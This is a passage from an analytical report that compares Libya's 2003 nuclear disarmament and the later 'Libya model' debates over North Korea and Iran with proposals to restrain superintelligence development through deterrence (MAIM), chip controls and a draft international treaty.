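The legal argument would do little to reassure another ruler who was thinking of disarming. He wants to know whether he will survive, and a promise that lapses if he shoots at demonstrators gives him little security if he thinks he may have to shoot. Gaddafi himself had worried about a popular uprising with Western support. To reassure him fully, the United States and Britain would have had to promise not to intervene while he crushed it, and he would have had little reason to believe them.

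### Whether the program could have saved him

In an interview during the 2011 war, Saif al-Islam drew the lesson "that you have to be strong". Many people have since concluded that his father would have survived if he had kept his nuclear program. Whether they are right depends on how far the program would have got by 2011.

In 2003 Libya had enriched no uranium and had at most one small working cascade, and the CIA had penetrated its supplier's network. The Libyans themselves estimated that they needed five more years, until 2008, to build a bomb, but Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program was very unlikely to succeed at all. So if Gaddafi had refused the deal, NATO would probably have faced a Libya with more centrifuges but no weapon.

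A country cannot retaliate with an unfinished weapon, and its program gives enemies a reason to strike before the weapon is finished. Iran's experience suggests that even a very advanced program may not deter an attack. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before June 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Weapons generally need uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and reaching 60 percent takes most of the work required. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites anyway.

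A finished nuclear bomb, and a missile that could carry it to southern Europe, would very likely have made NATO governments much more cautious. Högklint points out that nobody has made a serious attempt to overthrow North Korea's government since it built nuclear weapons. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had invaded North Korea in the decades before its first test either, and the country also has an alliance with China and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. A bomb would not have stopped Libyans from rebelling, and the prospect of rebels capturing it might have given outsiders a new reason to send troops.

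Still, a usable weapon would probably have helped Gaddafi in 2011. But in 2003 his program was unfinished, and he could either give it up or hold on to it for years while Bush, who had just invaded Iraq, threatened to destroy it. The deal ended his isolation, and he ruled for almost eight more years.

### The "Libya model"

Bush and Blair wanted other governments to copy Libya, which was one reason they wanted to relieve sanctions. William Tobey told Pauly that they had discussed this explicitly at Camp David, and Robert Joseph recalled wanting to show that states which disarmed openly and verifiably would benefit. Cheney, meanwhile, was crediting the Iraq war for Libya's decision. So from the start, some officials saw Libya as evidence that disarming brought benefits, while others saw it as evidence that threats worked.

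North Korea offered a third interpretation in March 2011, during the bombing of Libya. It called the 2003 agreement "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as quoted by The Soufan Center, an American research group. In 2016, its state news agency said that Saddam and Gaddafi had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programs.

The phrase "Libya model" caused trouble in the spring of 2018, when the United States and North Korea were preparing a summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. Bolton, whom the White House had shut out of the Libya talks, was now Trump's national security adviser. The South China Morning Post reported that Fox News asked him whether North Korea would have to give up everything before the United States made concessions. Bolton replied, "We have very much in mind the Libya model from 2003, 2004," though he added that Libya's program had been much smaller.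 This fairly described the final weapons talks, since the CIA's negotiator had refused to offer anything before verification, but it left out the earlier exchange over Lockerbie and the work that went into reassuring Gaddafi.

Antony Blinken, deputy secretary of state under Obama, said the Chinese had told him the Libyan model "did not inspire confidence in Pyongyang", according to Hot Air's *Libya as a model for disarmament?* (2018). North Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, confirmed this on 16 May. In his full statement, in BBC's *North Korea*, he rejected the formula of "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards" and accused Washington of wanting to impose Libya's fate on North Korea. He also called it absurd to compare a nuclear weapon state with Libya, "which had been at the initial stage of nuclear development".

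Trump tried to calm things down the next day but added to the confusion. He said the Libyan model was not what he had in mind, because "we decimated that country", whereas Kim would stay in power and be "running his country". Trump evidently meant the war of 2011, while Bolton had meant the agreement of 2003. Then, as Democracy Now! reported, Trump added that "that model would take place if we don't make a deal". He was now presenting Libya's destruction as what would happen to a ruler who refused a deal, although Gaddafi had accepted one. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning on 21 May, and when an interviewer asked whether it was a threat, he said it was "more of a fact".

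Another North Korean vice foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, called Pence's remarks "ignorant and stupid" and spoke of a "nuclear-to-nuclear showdown". Trump canceled the summit on 24 May, citing North Korea's hostility. Pyongyang responded mildly, planning resumed within a day or so, and the two leaders met in June as scheduled.

Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, revived the phrase in April 2025, as the United States and Iran prepared for nuclear talks. Eichner, in *Netanyahu outlines Israel’s demands for Iran nuclear deal ahead of US-Iran talks*, quotes him as wanting an agreement that was "Libyan style: They go in, blow up the installations, dismantle all of the equipment". He meant complete dismantling under American supervision. The Libyans, though, had helped the Americans load the nuclear equipment onto aircraft and ships, and nobody had blown it up.

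Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said a Libya-style deal belonged to Israeli dreams "that will never come true". The Iranian news agency Tasnim called Libya's agreement a deception, and another outlet, Fararu, said Libya had left itself defenseless by shipping its equipment to the West. In The New Arab's *Can the Libya model work for Iran’s nuclear programme?* (2025), two Iranian analysts made the more practical objection that Libya had bought its program abroad, while Iran had built its own over two decades and its scientists would still know how to enrich uranium after the machines were gone. One of them, Alireza Majidi, suspected that Netanyahu had chosen the comparison to make Iran walk out.

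### What North Korea and Iran learned

Governments have good reasons to cite Gaddafi whether or not his fate influenced them. Citing him justifies a weapons program they want anyway and puts the blame on Washington. To show that Libya changed their decisions, one would need evidence that they decided differently after 2011, or a record of leaders discussing Libya when they made the decision.

North Korea made its main nuclear decisions too early for Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 to have caused them. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear device in 2006 and revealed new uranium plants in late 2010. The Soufan Center suggests that Libya's example drove Kim Jong Un to seek a working deterrent. That is possible, since Kim took power two months after Gaddafi's death and North Korea's testing sped up under him, but he had inherited both the program and the quarrel with the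 United States. The demand for step-by-step rewards that Kim Kye Gwan made in 2018 also predated Gaddafi's fall. Before 2009, North Korea had obtained oil, sanctions relief and $25 million in frozen funds for promising to declare and disable its nuclear facilities, a promise it then broke. The 2018 statements do show that talk of Libya could disrupt a negotiation.

Iran's record is more mixed. In 2011 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for what Khamenei compared to a child's candy, and said Iran had expanded its program instead. Yet four years later Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the United States and other powers that restricted its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Khamenei's view of Libya clearly had not ruled out a bargain, but it may have influenced the terms he would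 accept. The deal let Iran keep its enrichment plants, which it could expand again if the other side cheated. But Iran had other reasons for wanting to keep them, including its claim to a right to enrich uranium for civil use.

Trump pulled the United States out of that agreement in 2018. New talks in 2025 stalled over an American demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Israel attacked Iran that June, and the United States joined in while negotiations were still under way, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out. On 28 February 2026, again during negotiations, the United States and Israel launched surprise attacks that began a much larger war. A cease-fire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon broke down. By November most of the fighting had stopped, but an American naval blockade of Iranian ports remained,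 and inspectors still could not verify how much of Iran's enriched uranium had survived or where it was.

Libya let its equipment be shipped abroad, but Iran now refuses to let that uranium leave. On 21 October 2026, Naharnet's *Iran tells Pakistani mediator it rejects moving enriched uranium out of country* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had told Pakistan's army chief that "not even a tiny bit" would leave. Iran had earlier hinted that it might dilute the material at home. Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry ruled out a transfer again on 9 November. Two days later, Rezaei said that Iran had informed Russia, the most likely destination, of this. Ya Libnan's *Iran won’t allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026) adds that the supreme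 leader had issued a directive on the subject.

In October, Iranian officials gave the Pakistani mediator reasons for this refusal other than Gaddafi's example. Rezaei called the uranium a national asset and said there would be no negotiations until America took steps to build trust. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iranians believed that if they entered negotiations, the Americans "will attack us again". The United States had by then attacked Iran twice in the middle of talks, so Iran's own experience was enough to support his claim.

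## Can pressure restrain AI development as it restrained Libya?

### What has been proposed

Outsiders used sanctions, denial of supplies and threats of force against Libya and Iran. Proposals now call for the same pressures to keep states from racing to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built the first superintelligence might use it to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either danger would give rivals reason to wreck the project. They would start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. If every government expects this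 response, a bid for dominance isn't worth starting.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat as leverage for inspections. They reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They present MAIM as deterrence, but the threat becomes compellence, as it was in Libya, when a state has already begun such a project and would have to stop it.

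Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, prefer a treaty. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits *training*, the computation that produces an AI model. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs of more than 10^22. (The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24.) Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

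American and Chinese inspectors would approve each monitored run on the spot. Both countries would keep their own intelligence efforts, and the coalition's technical staff would have to share everything the staff learned with both. A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then request an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. However, the executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

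If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also authorizes "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any member could take them against any state, inside or outside the coalition, if there were credible evidence of a forbidden project. They are meant as a last resort. The attacker would have to announce the conditions for stopping and could not use them as a pretext for regime change. As precedents for coercion, Scher and colleagues cite sanctions and attacks on Iran's nuclear program and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. They do not cite Libya, although Libya handed its program over.

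Governments already restrict access to AI chips. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a broader Biden-era rule two days before it took effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, found gaps in enforcement of the remaining controls that July. Singapore had charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents had found at least eleven organizations trying to rent such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of the article, but the examples come from press reports.

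As of December 2026, no agreement limits how capable the leading powers may make their AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race, and days later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the Chinese proposal as an attempt to let Beijing set the rules.

### Three views of whether pressure can work

Hendrycks and colleagues expect pressure to work if the coercer can see a rival's project and control what it needs. They want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Dodge and Hochberg also rely on control of supplies, but to keep China behind, and they reject any treaty because they expect China to sign it and cheat. Libya gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' view. If the CIA had not penetrated Khan's network, the Americans would probably have had no cargo to seize at Taranto and no recording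 to play to the Libyans. But denying Libya supplies was not enough by itself, since Gaddafi turned to Khan after American pressure blocked his legal purchases.

Denial as Dodge and Hochberg describe it also differs from American pressure on Libya after 1998, because China could not end it by complying. It may slow China down, but it gives Chinese leaders no reason to restrain themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

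Others think threats need assurance to work. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers how to dissuade one AI power from attacking another's projects. Citing Pauly's work on the assurance dilemma, he warns that promises, like threats, can lack credibility. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He also discusses deliberately leaving American data centers open to attack to reassure China, but points out that a government cannot do this while also protecting them as well as possible.

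MAIM has the same difficulty. Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states monitor and sabotage the work. They list how to make a promise of non-aggression credible among the open questions.

A third group doubts that nuclear experience applies to AI at all. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI's civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty. Inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether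 it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. They suspect that it is too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures.

These objections are strongest against rules about what an AI system may do. They are weaker against limits on chips, which are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Hatz finds that many researchers have turned to chips for this reason. Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

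### Libya and AI compared

Libya is nearly absent from this literature. Hatz's review does not mention it. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a course reading from AI Safety Fundamentals, mentions it in one sentence, which says that Libya "voluntarily abandoned" its program. A search found no authors who compare Libya with AI, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

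Libya in 2003 had fewer than six million people and no powerful ally. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI won't change how nuclear weapons limit coercion, because a nuclear state can answer a threat to something vital by raising the risk of nuclear war. Bombing Chinese data centers would therefore endanger the United States in a way that bombing Tripoli never did, and Chinese leaders would have reason to think the United States was bluffing if it threatened to do so. Covert sabotage is less risky, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may do little damage. Libya is a closer parallel for a small country that refuses to join an agreement the United States and China already support.

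Gaddafi's program earned nothing and had few defenders outside the government and the armed forces. AI already has paying users throughout the economy, and private companies do most of the work. In Libya the people who wanted foreign investment favored yielding to outside pressure, but in the United States and China many investors would lose money from a halt. The draft agreement is meant to limit opposition by allowing continued use of existing models and encouraging specialized systems, such as those for drug discovery. States would mainly be giving up more powerful models that nobody has built yet. Libya, which had crates of centrifuge parts but no bomb, also gave up something it had not built, but states developing AI have much better grounds for expecting their projects to succeed.

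Nuclear weapons programs and AI development both depend on equipment that is hard to make. Libya could not make centrifuge rotors or uranium hexafluoride gas, so losing its supplier would have crippled its program. Most countries are just as dependent on foreign AI chips. China is less dependent because it has its own chip industry, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

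AI developers also need less computing power each year to get the same result. Nothing similar happened with centrifuges while Libya was buying them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the draft agreement would no longer require approval to train it. This is partly why Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research.

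Shipping Libya's centrifuges to Tennessee deprived Libya of them, but handing over a trained AI model might not deprive a country of it, because anyone with access can copy its *weights*, the long lists of numbers that make it up. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after a developer has published them. The closest Libyan parallel is the warhead drawings. Libya handed over a set, but inspectors could never establish whether it had held others. Taking away a country's chips would still help, since it needs many of them to train a stronger model or to run an existing one on a large scale, but its researchers would keep their knowledge. Libya's engineers could barely assemble the plant they had bought, whereas a leading AI power has thousands of people who could start again. The draft agreement would have officials interview such people and track where they work.

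A government that declared its AI facilities would fear, as Gaddafi did, that it was giving the other side a pretext. A more practical worry is that its rivals could use the declaration to find targets. Under the draft agreement, a member could attack based on its own reading of the evidence, and the council would review the attack. Even a government that intended to comply would therefore have a reason to hide something.

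Each side would also need a bigger promise than Gaddafi did. He had to believe that the United States and Britain would leave him in power. They did for a little over seven years, until a different American administration joined the war against him. China would have to believe that the United States would neither attack it nor secretly build superintelligence, and the United States would have to believe the same of China. But both would have one advantage over Gaddafi, because each could resume its program if the other cheated, while he had shipped away the only thing he had to bargain with.

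### When the program is worth more than the threat

In the earlier calculation, a government complies when B + (p − q)C is greater than V, the value it puts on its program. If the reward B is still 10 and the punishment C is still 100, B + (p − q)C is at most 110, reached when punishment is certain for defiance (p = 1) and impossible after compliance (q = 0). That would have been enough to move the government in the illustration, which valued its program at 40. But a government that thinks leading in AI will decide its place in the world, and so values its program at 200, will defy the threat however good the assurance. The coercer could threaten something worse, but a worse threat against a nuclear power is also harder to believe, so raising C may lower p.

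Supporters of a ban reply that V is not fixed. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, concedes that a reckless state might accept a 5 percent chance of killing everyone for a 95 percent chance of wealth and power. It argues that the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would want a ban for their own sake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government values success at 200 and disaster at −1,000. If it puts the chance of disaster at r, its program is worth 200(1 − r) − 1,000r, or 200 − 1,200r.

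| Believed chance of disaster | Value of the program | Result with p = 1 and q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | Defies |
| 5% | 140 | Defies |
| 10% | 80 | Complies |
| 20% | −40 | Would stop without pressure |

A modest change in what leaders believe AI is worth could matter more than any change in the threat they face. Gaddafi also acted on what he believed his weapons program was worth.

The table assumes, however, that a government that stops also escapes the disaster. If a rival carries on, the government that stopped gives up the prize and still faces much of the danger. Fear of the technology therefore gives a government good reason to stop only if it expects the others to stop too, which is why MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats the race as a coordination problem. Leaders also have to be afraid, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government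 was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Lessons for designing an agreement

Gaddafi could settle the Lockerbie dispute in 1999 because the United States and Britain had said which sanctions would end if he did. A comparable offer to China would name the chip restrictions that would end once inspectors had verified its compliance, whatever happened in other disputes. This would be hard to arrange because the restrictions are also meant to hold back China's armed forces, so an American president would be reluctant to lift them in return for compliance on AI alone. It would also be hard to keep Taiwan out of the talks, since it produces most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

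Showing evidence in private also helped in Libya, because it let Gaddafi's officials admit to the program without a public humiliation. The draft agreement allows five days for an explanation, which could serve the same purpose if the accuser kept quiet in the meantime. But the CIA had a shipload of centrifuge parts and a recording, while evidence about AI will often be less clear, since the same chips can run a permitted program or a forbidden one. An accuser may also refuse to show what it knows for fear of revealing how it found out.

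Libya had to disarm first and felt cheated by the rewards that followed. Smaller exchanges would give both sides something to lose at each step. Scher and colleagues sketch such a path, in which the United States and China would start with a joint declaration, move on to yearly confidential disclosures about their most dangerous systems, and test verification methods before accepting any limits. This approach could be too slow. Libya took more than four years to get from its first secret meeting with the Americans to its announcement, and AI could change a great deal in that time. Some rewards given early, such as chips, would also be hard to take back if the agreement later collapsed.

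Both sides would need to agree on what was promised, and the promise would have to outlast the people who made it. Saif al-Islam told an Arabic newspaper in 2003 that "America has committed itself to defend us", according to the Atlantic Council, although the Americans had given no written guarantee. Writing the terms down would prevent that kind of misunderstanding, but it would not bind later governments. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 missile treaty had no end date and that the United States left it in 2019. Under their draft, a member could leave with a year's notice if it first gave up its large chip clusters or made them unusable.

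They also mention ways to build the commitment into the hardware. Each side could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. A new president could not cancel such an arrangement just by announcing it. But each country would be giving its main rival the means to shut down part of its economy, and might fear that the rival would use it in an unrelated dispute. The draft's ban on regime change has a similar limit, since it applies only to attacks meant to stop superintelligence. It would not have protected Gaddafi in 2011, when NATO went to war over his treatment of protesters.
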